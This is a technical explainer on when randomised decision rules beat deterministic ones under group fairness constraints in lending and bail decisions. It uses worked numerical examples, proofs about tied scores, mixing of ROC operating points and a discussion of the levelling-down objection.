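# Randomised decision rules under group fairness constraints

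## Decision rules, group fairness constraints and the role of chance

A decision rule turns what an institution knows about a person into a decision about that person. Banks use such rules to grant or refuse loans, and courts use them to release or detain defendants. A deterministic rule always gives two people with the same file the same decision. A randomised rule gives them the same probability of a favourable decision but determines each person's result by a random draw, so their results can differ.

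Group fairness constraints are conditions on a decision rule's results for each group. For example, a bank might have to lend to equal shares of men and women, or to equal shares of the men and women who would repay. The rule that would otherwise be best for the bank usually violates such a constraint, so the bank has to find the best rule that satisfies it. Randomising can improve the bank's best rule only under such a constraint, which takes two lines to prove. Whether it does depends on the distribution of people's scores and on the rules the bank may choose from.

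### A lender

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a lender in terms that fit most of this literature. An applicant has features x, such as salary and credit history, and belongs to a group z. The lender's decision d is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. A constant c between 0 and 1 represents the lender's costs. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a refusal earns nothing. The lender's utility is the expected value of d(y − c). With c = 0.7, lending is profitable if more than 70% of the loans are repaid.

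The lender does not know y at the time of the decision. It works from a score p(x, z), the estimated probability that the applicant repays, and for now the estimate can count as correct. Write π(x, z) for the probability that the rule accepts an applicant. Then:

utility = E[d(y − c)] = E[π(x, z) · (p(x, z) − c)]

Each applicant adds (p − c) times a number between 0 and 1 to the total, so the total is largest when that number is 1 for every applicant with p > c and 0 for every applicant with p < c.

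That is a threshold rule with its cut-off at c, and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derive it the same way in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. A coin toss cannot improve on it. Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.9. Accepting is worth 0.2 in expectation and refusing is worth 0, so deciding by a fair coin is worth 0.1, which is less than accepting. The coin does no harm only at a score of exactly c, where accepting is also worth 0. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, state the same result for a decision maker who wants to be right as often as possible, in which case the cut-off is one half.

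In this invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and all applicants in the same row have the same score.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| A | 0.86 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| A | 0.56 | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| B | 0.83 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| B | 0.50 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 0.06 | 50 | 3 | 47 |

With c = 0.7 the lender accepts 64 people from group A and 36 from group B. Borrowers repay 90 of the 100 loans, and the total utility over all applicants is 90 − 70 = 20.

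### Four definitions of group fairness

*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(d = 1 | z = A) = P(d = 1 | z = B)

| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The lender gets these counts with a cut-off of 0.9 in group A and 0.5 in group B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two older objections to this definition. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same share of each. The definition also rules out perfectly accurate decisions whenever the groups repay at different rates. In this example, a lender who knew every outcome would break the rule by accepting 80 people from group A and 40 from group B.

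Their own proposal, *equal opportunity*, looks only at people with the good outcome:

P(d = 1 | y = 1, z = A) = P(d = 1 | y = 1, z = B)

| Group | Would repay | Of these, accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 75% |

*Predictive equality* is the same condition for people with the bad outcome. It requires equal false positive rates, a false positive being a loan to someone who defaults:

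P(d = 1 | y = 0, z = A) = P(d = 1 | y = 0, z = B)

| Group | Would default | Of these, accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| B | 60 | 6 | 10% |

This last definition is easy to misread across fields. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write about bail, where the "positive" decision is detention and a false positive is a detained person who would not have committed a violent crime. Equal false positive rates there protect the people with the good outcome, whom equal opportunity protects in lending.

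*Equalised odds*, also from Hardt and colleagues, combines the last two conditions:

P(d = 1 | y, z = A) = P(d = 1 | y, z = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

| Group | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| B | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

No single cut-off in group B produces that pair of rates. A cut-off that admits 6 defaulters also admits 30 repayers, and the lender would have to reject six of those repayers without being able to identify them. Hardt and colleagues achieve such pairs of rates by drawing the cut-off at random.

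A systematic review, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024), found that equal opportunity, statistical parity and equalised odds were the most common fairness measures in recent papers.

### When a constraint binds

A constraint binds when the best unconstrained rule violates it, so that meeting it lowers the utility. The lender's single cut-off at 0.7 already accepts 75% of the repayers in both groups, so equal opportunity does not bind and the utility stays at 20. The other three constraints bind. The best achievable utility falls to 17.8 under predictive equality, 16 under equalised odds and 15 under demographic parity.

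The numbers in the example were chosen so that equal opportunity could be met without any loss. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cut-off gives equal rates only if the groups' score distributions line up exactly, which hardly ever happens in practice. Equal average risk is not enough, because the rates depend on the share of each group that lies beyond the cut-off. In their data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, a single cut-off that detained 30% of defendants overall detained 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Equalising those two rates while still detaining 30% overall raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and equalising detention rates among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime raised it by 7%.

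The profit a lender gives up can differ greatly between fairness definitions. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and assumed a lender who profits when more than 82% of borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

Fairness constraints can allow some difference between groups. The "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which is similar to demographic parity but looser, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Zeng and colleagues allow a gap of some size δ between the groups. If the best unconstrained rule already stays within δ, the constraint has no effect. As δ shrinks in equal steps, each step loses at least as much utility as the one before. In the example,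 the acceptance rates start 28 percentage points apart. Closing the first 14 points lowers utility by 2.2 units, and closing the other 14 lowers it by 2.8.

To satisfy demographic parity, the lender had to use two cut-offs, which required knowing each person's group. A rule is group-aware if it may use z when deciding and group-blind if it may not. The difference is partly legal. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work with group-aware rules but note that the law may prohibit them. Blindness is seldom complete, though. If other features correlate strongly enough with z, a group-blind rule can still come close to treating the groups differently, and Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a trained system ended up with group-specific cut-offs this way.

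### Randomised rules and the arithmetic of averages

A randomised rule is a function π from (x, z) into the interval from 0 to 1. Much of the literature says "policy" for rule and "stochastic" for randomised. A deterministic rule is the special case in which π only equals 0 or 1. The best randomised rule can therefore never be worse than the best deterministic one, as Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) observe in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, but it may be no better.

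Everything defined so far is linear in π. The acceptance rate of group A is the average of π over its members. The acceptance rate among its repayers is the average of π with each member weighted by p, and among its defaulters the weight is 1 − p. Utility is the average of π · (p − c). The share of accepted applicants who repay is not linear in π, because it is a ratio whose denominator depends on π. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) therefore leaves parity of that share out of its framework.

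A mixture is a randomised rule that draws one of several deterministic rules with fixed probabilities and applies it. By linearity, its rates and utility are the weighted averages of those of the deterministic rules. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the unconstrained rule (64% and 36% accepted, utility 20) and the rule for demographic parity (50% and 50%, utility 15). The mixture accepts 57% and 43%, with a utility of 17.5. Compared with the unconstrained rule, it halves the gap in acceptance rates, with half the loss of utility that full demographic parity would bring.

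A deterministic rule does better than this mixture. If the lender keeps the cut-off of 0.7 in group B and raises it to 0.9 in group A, it accepts 50% and 36%, which is the same gap of 14 points, and the utility is 17.8. A mixture always gives the lender a result between those of the two rules it combines, and another deterministic rule may do better.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) describes the randomised rules geometrically as the convex hull of the deterministic rules, meaning the set of deterministic rules with every hole and hollow filled in. Randomising helps only if it produces rules beyond the deterministic Pareto front. This front consists of the deterministic rules that no other deterministic rule beats on one goal without losing on the other. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) prove that randomising extends the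 front only where it curves inward. Wilms and Heitz find that, for a wide class of fairness measures, group-specific deterministic cut-offs make up the whole front. Their construction assumes that rates vary continuously with the cut-off, which fails when a sizeable share of a group has exactly the same score.

### Three reasons for chance

The best final rule can involve chance. A lender who knows all the scores and has nothing left to learn can still do better with a lottery for some applicants than with any deterministic rule that meets the fairness constraint. Agarwal and Deshpande construct a small population in which this happens under demographic parity. Such a lottery is permanent, because dropping it would either lower utility or violate the constraint.

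Chance can also be a by-product of training. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues fits a series of models, changing the penalties for unfairness between rounds, and returns their average. This average is a mixture, so the system makes a decision by drawing one of the models at random and applying it. Because the randomness comes from the training method, its use does not show that a single deterministic model would have done worse.

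The remaining use of chance is to gather data. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a deterministic rule can keep repeating an old mistake. Kilbertus and colleagues have the lender accept every kind of applicant with some positive probability while it learns. In their set-up the best final rule is deterministic, and the lender uses randomness to find it. They add that the lender does not strictly need a random draw, since accepting every n-th applicant would also work.

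Much of the literature reports that "randomisation helps" without specifying in which of these senses, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. For example, a mixture of trained models scoring well on a benchmark is weak evidence that the best fair rule is randomised.

The kinds of evidence also differ. A proof can settle whether a randomised rule beats every deterministic one, but only under its assumptions, which usually include exact knowledge of the scores. Benchmark experiments drop that assumption and show how a method performs on a limited sample of real records, which earlier decisions may already have filtered. In a simulated deployment, researchers can follow a lender through many rounds of decisions and see what the refused applicants would have done, because the researchers specify the model that generates the outcomes. The results therefore depend on how realistic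 that model is.

None of this settles which of the four definitions a lender ought to satisfy. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) treats the choice of measure as an ethical question that comes before the modelling. Whether a lottery is an acceptable way to treat an applicant is the same kind of question. Kilbertus and colleagues would get ideal data by deciding every early case with a fair coin, but they reject this because in a court it would mean releasing defendants on a coin flip.

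## Proofs: tied scores can make the best fair rule a randomised one

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that a lender that knows every applicant's score exactly does not need a lottery to satisfy demographic parity, as long as the scores spread smoothly between 0 and 1. The best rule accepts everyone in group A whose score reaches one cut-off and everyone in group B whose score reaches another. The best rule under predictive equality has the same form but different cut-offs. But for some populations in which many people share a score, a lottery does better than every deterministic rule.

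### Why thresholds win when scores are continuous

The proof for demographic parity starts with any rule that accepts the same share of both groups, say 30%, and replaces it with one that accepts the highest-scoring 30% of each group. The acceptance rates stay the same, and utility goes up unless the old rule already accepted exactly those people. The lender then only has to choose the best share to accept.

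Predictive equality needs one more step, because the share of defaulters who get a loan must stay fixed. Suppose a rule accepts some low scorers in a group and rejects some high scorers. The lender can replace low scorers with high scorers while keeping the expected number of accepted defaulters the same. Low scorers default more often, so the lender can accept more than one high scorer for each low scorer it drops. The new rule makes more loans without adding defaulters, so all the extra loans go to repayers. Both arguments leave each group's rate unchanged, so thresholds are also best when the constraint allows a fixed gap between groups.

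Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the scores have a positive density on the interval from 0 to 1. This means that every stretch of the interval contains some people and that no single score belongs to a sizeable share of them. Under this assumption, the lender can reach any acceptance rate with some cut-off, and only one rule is best.

With tied scores, the replacement step can fail. If half of a group scores exactly 0.75 and the rest score less, the acceptance rate jumps from 0 to 50% when the cut-off is lowered past 0.75. A lender that wants to accept 30% of the group should still prefer higher scores, but no deterministic cut-off gives that rate.

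Ties also limit Wilms and Heitz's theorem about group-specific cut-offs, although they state it for arbitrary populations. Under some of their fairness measures, the best rule accepts the people *below* a cut-off. The proof sorts the scores into narrow bins, allows a fractional decision in the bin that contains the cut-off, and then shrinks the bins. If scores are continuous, the share of people in that bin shrinks to zero. But if a fifth of the group scores exactly 0.75 and the cut-off is there, the bin always contains at least that fifth, so the fractional decision remains. A very small example refutes the theorem for arbitrary populations.

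### A population in which a lottery wins

The example comes from Agarwal and Deshpande. They give it in probabilities, which correspond to these numbers in a population of 240:

| Group | Score | People | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

People in the same row have identical files. The goal is to make as few errors as possible, where an error is accepting someone with the bad outcome or rejecting someone with the good one.

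Without a constraint, the best rule accepts all of group A and makes 30 errors there. It rejects the 60 people in group B with a score of 0 and makes no errors on them. For the other 60 people in group B, it makes 30 errors whether it accepts or rejects them. The total is 60 errors in 240 decisions, an error rate of 1/4.

This rule violates demographic parity because it accepts 100% of group A and at most 50% of group B. A deterministic rule must accept all of group A or none of it, and parity requires the same rate in group B, so it must accept all 240 people or reject them all. Accepting everyone gives 30 + 30 + 60 = 120 errors, and rejecting everyone gives 90 + 30 = 120. The best error rate for a deterministic rule that satisfies parity is therefore 1/2, which is no better than deciding without the files.

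Now let the rule accept the 60 people in group B who score 0.50, reject the 60 who score 0, and accept half of group A by lottery. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%. On average, 15 of the 60 people accepted from group A have the bad outcome, and 45 of the 60 rejected have the good one. Adding the 30 errors in group B gives 90 errors, a rate of 3/8. Demographic parity therefore adds half as many errors with the lottery as it does with the deterministic rule.

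Equal opportunity needs no lottery on the same data. The unconstrained rule that accepts all of group A and the 0.50 scorers in group B already accepts everyone with the good outcome in both groups. Predictive equality does call for a lottery, though with different odds:

| Constraint | Errors, best deterministic rule | Errors, best randomised rule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | None |
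| Equal opportunity | 60 | 60 | None |
| Predictive equality | 120 | 100 | A third of group A gets in |
| Demographic parity | 120 | 90 | Half of group A gets in |

The unconstrained rule satisfies equal opportunity here only because nobody with a score of 0 has the good outcome. If six of the 60 people with that score had it, the rule would accept all 90 good-outcome people in group A but only 30 of the 36 in group B. A deterministic rule could then equalise the two rates only by accepting everyone or no one, which would produce at least 114 errors. A lottery that accepts 100 of the 120 people in group A would equalise them with 76 errors.

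### Why at most one of two groups needs a lottery

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best randomised rule under demographic parity always accepts the same top fraction r of each group, as in the example. If the cutoff falls within a group's block of tied scores, the rule accepts everyone above the block, rejects everyone below it, and draws lots within it.

The proof uses the same replacement step as before, and randomising makes it work for every population. At a fixed acceptance rate r, a rule may give some people a chance of acceptance while people with higher scores in the same group still have a chance of rejection. Moving a little of that chance from the lower scorers to the higher scorers keeps the rate at r and reduces the expected errors. Only the rule that fills each group from the top cannot be improved this way. If tied scores mean that no cut-off accepts exactly the top 30%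 of a group, the rule can still accept 30% by holding a lottery among the people tied at the boundary.

The lender still has to choose r. Suppose it raises r slightly, which admits the next thin slice of both groups, and let S be the average score of the people in that slice. Admitting them adds an error for each person with the bad outcome, a share 1 − S, and removes one for each person with the good outcome, a share S. The number of errors therefore changes by 1 − 2S per person admitted. As r grows, the lender moves to lower scores, so S never rises and 1 − 2S never falls. The error curve is therefore convex in r, and any local minimum that a search finds is also a global minimum.

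In the example, the first half of group A scores 0.75 and the first half of group B scores 0.50. S is therefore 0.625, and each further person admitted removes a quarter of an error on average. Beyond r = 50%, the next people in group B score 0, so S drops to 0.375 and each further person adds a quarter of an error on average. The total number of errors falls from 120 to 90 at r = 50%, then rises back to 120.

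With tied scores, the curve consists of straight pieces. It bends only where the lender reaches the end of a block of tied scores in one of the groups. Such a curve always has a lowest point at a bend or an end, so the lender only has to check those values of r. At a bend, at least one group needs no lottery because its tied block has just been used up, so with two groups the lender draws lots in at most one. By the same reasoning, three groups need at most two lotteries.

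Ties alone do not make a lottery necessary. The lender in the previous section, with costs of c = 0.7, had only three different scores in each group. Its best rule under demographic parity accepted half of each group, and in both groups a block of tied scores ended exactly there. If c rises to 0.75, the best fraction to accept drops to 36%. A block ends at that point in group B, but in group A it falls inside the top block of 50 people, so the lender has to choose 36 of those 50 by lot. This earns the lender about 10.6, compared with 10 for the best deterministic rule. The gain is small, and much smaller than in Agarwal and Deshpande's example, because a fairly good deterministic rule was available.

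The argument carries over to predictive equality, with r as the common false positive rate. At a score p, the lender accepts p/(1 − p) expected repayers for each expected defaulter, and this ratio rises with p. So the lender should again accept applicants in each group from the highest score down, until it has accepted a share r of that group's defaulters. The error curve is convex in r for the same reason as before, and it bends where one group's cutoff moves to a new score. Agarwal and Deshpande note that equal opportunity works the same way. The only difference from demographic parity is that the two groups usually end up with different acceptance rates.

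### Three other ways to describe the lottery

Allowing some tolerance around exact parity might make the lottery unnecessary. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derive the most accurate rule when the acceptance rates may differ by up to δ. They build on the Neyman–Pearson argument from statistics, which is used to find the test most likely to detect a real effect while keeping false alarms at a set rate. When the data take only a few values, such a test may also need a random draw at the boundary to hit that rate exactly.

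Their rule moves the two cut-offs away from one half in opposite directions. If the unconstrained rule favours group A, then:

cut-off in A = 1/2 + t/(2 · share of A in the population)

cut-off in B = 1/2 − t/(2 · share of B in the population)

The smaller group's cut-off moves further, since errors in that group affect fewer people. The number t is just large enough to bring the gap down to δ. The rule may use a lottery to decide for people who score exactly at a cut-off. If the scores have densities, nobody scores exactly at a cut-off and the rule is deterministic.

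In the population of 240, t is 1/4, so the cut-offs are 0.75 and 0.25. With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, the lottery admits 70% of group A, and the expected errors fall from 90 to 78. The best deterministic rule still makes 120 errors at every tolerance below 50 points, because it can accept only all or none of group A. A tolerance therefore makes the lottery unnecessary only if it is at least as large as the jumps that the ties cause.

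Zeng and colleagues omit the lottery from the algorithm they propose for practical use. The algorithm estimates the scores, searches for the t at which the gap reaches δ, and applies the cut-offs deterministically. With the exact scores of the 240 people, the search would stop at t = 1/4, rejecting all of group A and accepting half of group B. The gap in favour of group A would become a gap of 50 points against it. Their 2024 paper, which largely supersedes this one, adds methods that resample the training data or weight errors differently for each group.

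*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) removes the density assumption for a broad class of linear constraints. It requires that some lottery with the same odds for everyone would satisfy the constraint, which is always true under demographic parity. The best rule then sets a cut-off for each group and may use a lottery for people who score exactly at their group's cut-off.

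Alabdulmohsin's example, scaled to 120 people, has 60 who never have the good outcome, 40 who have it half the time and 20 who always have it. One group contains 30 of the 60 and all of the 40, and the other contains the remaining 50 people. The best rule accepts the 20 certain cases, which is 40% of their group. The paper then admits each of the 40 uncertain people with probability 1/2, but that would accept only 20 of the 70 people in their group, or 29%. Parity requires accepting 28 of the 40, so the probability should be 0.7. The corrected lottery still achieves parity without adding errors, because accepting and rejecting are equally good for people with a score of exactly one half. It makes 20 errors in total. The only deterministic rules that satisfy parity are to accept everyone or no one, and the better of these makes 40 errors.

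The algorithm in the same paper also randomises because it adds a small smoothing term γ, which makes the problem easier to solve by gradient descent. The term makes the probability of acceptance rise gradually from 0 to 1 across a narrow band of scores, so people inside the band face a lottery even if no two of them have the same score. This randomness is a by-product of training and disappears as γ goes to 0, but the lottery at a tied cut-off remains.

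Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, get the same effect without an explicit lottery by adding a tiny random number to each score at every decision. The 120 people who all score 0.75 then have slightly different scores, and a cut-off can admit any share of them. The noise does not change decisions for people whose scores are clearly above or below the cut-off. In Xian and Zhao's experiments, it shifts a score by at most 0.0001 in a yes-or-no problem, and by their bound it adds at most one error per 10,000 decisions.

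Xian and Zhao acknowledge that two people with the same file may get different decisions, which they could see as unfair. To avoid this, Xian and Zhao suggest switching off the noise and accepting a small gap between the groups. That works well if the tied blocks are small, but in the population of 240 the gap would be 50 points.

### When other details in the file can replace the lottery

A much older and more general result, in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951), gives a condition under which randomising is unnecessary. A statistician observes some data and chooses among a finite number of decisions without knowing which of several distributions the data came from. If none of these distributions has an atom, meaning a lump of probability that cannot be divided, then for every randomised rule there is a deterministic one with exactly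 the same expected loss under each distribution. *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets* (Dai and Feinberg, 2010) gives the modern definition: a measure is atomless if every set of positive size contains a smaller set of positive size.

The lender has four quantities to preserve: the accepted repayers and the accepted defaulters in each of the two groups. Utility and all the fairness constraints defined so far depend only on these. The proof first shows that the lender needs only a finite number of acceptance probabilities. Take all the people to whom the rule gives a probability of, say, 0.3. By a theorem of Lyapunov, some subset of them contains exactly 30% of their repayers and 30% of their defaulters in each group. The deterministic rule accepts everyone in that subset and rejects the rest of them. Repeating this for each probability gives a deterministic rule with the same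 rates and the same utility as the randomised one.

This requires only that no two *files* are identical, which is a weaker assumption than the one in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' theorem, that no two *scores* are tied. Suppose that 1,000 applicants all score 0.75 but the bank knows each one's income to the cent. It could accept those whose income ends in an even number of cents, probably about half of the repayers and half of the defaulters. A lottery is strictly better only if the tied people look the same in everything the rule may use. This is true in Agarwal and Deshpande's example because the whole population has only three kinds of file. Applicants with tied scores also look the same to a bank that buys a credit score and sees nothing else.

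Using the cents may not be much better than tossing a coin. The bank would give an applicant the same answer every time, but the answer would depend on a detail that has nothing to do with repayment. Hashing, which turns the details of a file into a number that looks random, relies on the same idea. The theorem shows that such a rule exists, but not that anyone could justify it to a rejected applicant.

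The theorem also covers more than yes-or-no decisions, with some limits. For decisions with a continuous range of options, such as the size of a loan, Dai and Feinberg cite an example in which no deterministic rule reproduces the full pattern of a randomised one. It is easier for a deterministic rule to match the randomised rule's expected losses, and *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) extends that part of the result to essentially any set of decisions.

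### How common ties are

Ties are normal when an institution uses a coarse score. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants, rates the risk of violent crime on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, a tenth of all defendants share each score, and moving a cut-off by one point can change a group's detention rate by ten percentage points or more. Ties also arise when a score is based on few features. Five yes-or-no questions produce at most 32 different sets of answers, so at least one set must be shared by more than 3% of people. A decision tree also creates ties because it assigns one score to everyone who ends up in the same branch.

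Models with many detailed features produce far fewer ties, and those ties matter less. If no score belongs to more than 1% of a group, some cut-off will bring the group's acceptance rate within half a percentage point of any target, so the rates of two such groups can come within one point of each other without a lottery. The case for randomising is strong only where scores are coarse or the law requires exact equality, which no one could verify in a sample of ordinary size.

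Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their density assumption relatively weak, because smoothing any distribution by an arbitrarily small amount satisfies it. This is mathematically correct. But if nothing else distinguishes people with tied scores, smoothing means adding a small random number to each person's score, as Xian and Zhao do, and the "deterministic" threshold on the smoothed scores is then a lottery among the tied people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues did something similar in their study of Broward County, where they replaced the ten-point COMPAS score with a finer one from a statistical model and broke the remaining ties at random.

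### What known probabilities leave out

All these proofs assume known scores, but a real lender has to estimate them. Xian and Zhao bound the resulting loss of utility by the average distance between the estimated and true scores, and find that the rule is more sensitive to these errors when the tolerance is small. Their fairness guarantee also depends on how well the system predicts group membership. Under equal opportunity, the "groups" are defined partly by the unknown outcome, so estimation errors also lead to fairness violations.

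The proofs also cover only expected rates, and the actual rates in one round of decisions can differ. If the lender tosses a separate coin for each of the 120 people in group A, the number accepted has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the acceptance rate will often miss 50% by four or five percentage points. Drawing exactly 60 names at random avoids this, but the lender can do that only if it has all the applications at once.

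The most important omission is probably that a tie may reflect how little the lender knows. Suppose that one more question on the form would divide group A into 60 people who all have the good outcome and 60 who have it half the time. The average score is still 0.75. The lender could now accept the 60 certain cases and the better half of group B, with no lottery, and it would make 60 errors instead of 90. That is also the minimum without a fairness constraint, so parity would add no errors. The proof that a lottery is optimal holds for a fixed set of features, and a lender that can ask another question may gain more from the answer than from the best lottery.

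## Proofs: equalised odds and restricted families of rules

If no two applicants have the same score, a lender can satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality with one cut-off per group and no randomisation. Equalised odds is harder because it constrains two rates in each group, and the lender has only one cut-off per group to adjust. A lender may also be unable to set a cut-off for each group, perhaps because the law forbids it or because a regulator has approved only a few scorecards. Randomisation can help in both cases, even if all the scores differ.

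### Why the groups' cut-offs rarely match

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how one group's false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) change as the lender lowers its cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get a loan. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the lender accepts nobody, to (1, 1), where it accepts everybody. If the score is informative, the lender accepts mostly repayers at first, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. If the score is useless, the curve is the diagonal line between those two endpoints.

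In this invented example, group A has 800 repayers and 200 defaulters. Scores vary within each band, so there are no ties.

| Score band in A | Repayers | Defaulters | Rates with the cut-off just below this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 320 | 6 | 40% of repayers, 3% of defaulters |
| 2 | 160 | 10 | 60%, 8% |
| 3 | 160 | 24 | 80%, 20% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 85%, 30% |
| 5 (lowest) | 120 | 140 | 100%, 100% |

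With costs of c = 0.7, the lender's best cut-off falls just below band 3, so the lender accepts 80% of group A's repayers and 20% of its defaulters. Group B has 500 repayers and 500 defaulters, and the lender's score is less informative about them. At the same cut-off, the lender accepts 60% of group B's repayers and 15% of its defaulters.

Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point of the plot. Hardt and colleagues observe that cut-offs alone can achieve this only where the curves meet, and they may meet only at the two ends. In the example, a stricter cut-off in A can reduce the share of repayers accepted to 60%, but it then accepts only 8% of the defaulters, well below the 15% in B. A cut-off that accepts 15% of the defaulters in A accepts more than 70% of the repayers.

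The height of a curve reflects how well the score separates repayers from defaulters, regardless of what share of the group repays. In the American credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, the scores were more accurate for white borrowers than for any minority. Those data cover four groups, and Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) note in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that more than two curves are very unlikely to cross at the same point.

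An exception occurs when the scores in one group are those of the other group plus a constant, for both repayers and defaulters. The two curves then coincide, and cut-offs that differ by that constant satisfy equalised odds without a lottery.

### Mixing two cut-offs

Group B's point lies below A's curve, and the lender can reach it in A by using a lottery. The lender keeps its cut-off in A but accepts each person above it with probability 0.75. A's true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 80% = 60% and its false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 20% = 15%, the same as in B.

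This lottery is a mixture of the old cut-off and a rule that rejects everyone. Because rates are averages, mixing two cut-offs puts a group's rates on the straight line between their two points on the curve. Two cut-offs are enough to reach any target between the diagonal and the curve, because a line from (0, 0) through the target meets the curve again further on, and the lender can mix the cut-off at that point with rejecting everyone.

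The best common point lies on the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group with that curve needs no lottery. In Small and colleagues' analysis of the credit data this was the Hispanic group, which faced a single cut-off. White applicants who scored between their group's two cut-offs had a 50% chance of a loan, and black applicants between theirs had a 97.2% chance. (Small and colleagues propose odds that rise smoothly with the score instead.)

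Several lotteries lead to the same point. The lender could accept everyone in band 1 of group A and give everyone in bands 2 to 4 a 4/9 chance of acceptance. This also accepts 480 repayers and 30 defaulters on average, so its utility is the same, but only 414 people face a draw, compared with 680 in the first version. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues chose the version in which the fewest people face a draw.

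The lender can get the same result without a lottery by accepting bands 1 and 3 and rejecting band 2, because bands 1 and 3 together contain exactly 480 repayers and 30 defaulters. This is an instance of the theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz. The rule is unattractive because it rejects 170 people who score higher than 184 of the people it accepts. Under equalised odds with continuous scores, the lottery therefore does better than any pair of cut-offs, but only as well as the best deterministic rule of any kind.

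Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, conclude more strongly that deterministic rules cannot in general attain equalised odds. Their theorem shows that, to attain it, a particular deterministic rule must accept the same share of repayers in every group and the same share of defaulters in every group. They are right that a rule fitted for accuracy will hardly ever meet this condition by accident. With coarse data, there may be no useful deterministic rule that meets it. But with continuous features and a finite number of groups, a rule like the one that skips band 2 always exists.

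### The levelling-down objection

The lottery in A denies loans to 160 people who would have repaid, and nobody in B gains anything. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, connect such cases with the "levelling-down objection", which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1995. The objection is that if equality is all that matters, making the better-off worse off counts as an improvement even when it benefits no one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness methods level down by default. In cancer screening, for example, levelling down means missing tumours that the system could have found.

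The objection is to equalised odds and would hold even without the lottery, because the deterministic rule that skips band 2 turns away just as many repayers.

One reply is that the lender would not normally leave B's cut-off unchanged. Group B now limits what the lender can do in A, so a looser cut-off in B benefits the lender in both groups. Suppose that a looser cut-off in B accepts 69% of repayers and 21% of defaulters, and an even looser one accepts 80% and 35%. For each cut-off, the lender uses a new lottery to match A's acceptance rates to B's.

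| Rule | Repayers accepted, A / B | Defaulters accepted, A / B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 640 / 300 | 40 / 75 | 201.5 |
| A matched to B's old rates | 480 / 300 | 30 / 75 | 160.5 |
| A matched to a looser cut-off in B | 552 / 345 | 42 / 105 | 166.2 |
| A matched to B at 80% of repayers | 640 / 400 | 70 / 175 | 140.5 |

The looser cut-off loses 7.5 units in B but gains 13.2 in A. Forty-five more repayers in B get a loan, while 88 repayers in A still lose theirs. This reply depends on the groups' repayment rates. If A and B repaid equally often, the best cut-off for B alone would also be best under the constraint, and B would gain nothing.

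The extra loans to B may not all help the borrowers either. In Weerts and colleagues' lending example, a loan harms a borrower who later defaults. By that standard, the looser cut-off helps 45 people and harms 30 in B, the group the constraint was supposed to protect.

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds because it gives the lender, who can collect better data, an incentive to do so. Without a constraint, a lender that predicts poorly for a small group can turn most of that group away. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for one group cost the lender money in every group. In the example, data that lifted B's curve to the level of A's would let the lender accept 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, for a utility of 214. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting a finished score only after the options for better data have run out. This defence is weaker when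 the lender cannot get better data, and it does little for the repayers whom the lender rejects in the meantime.
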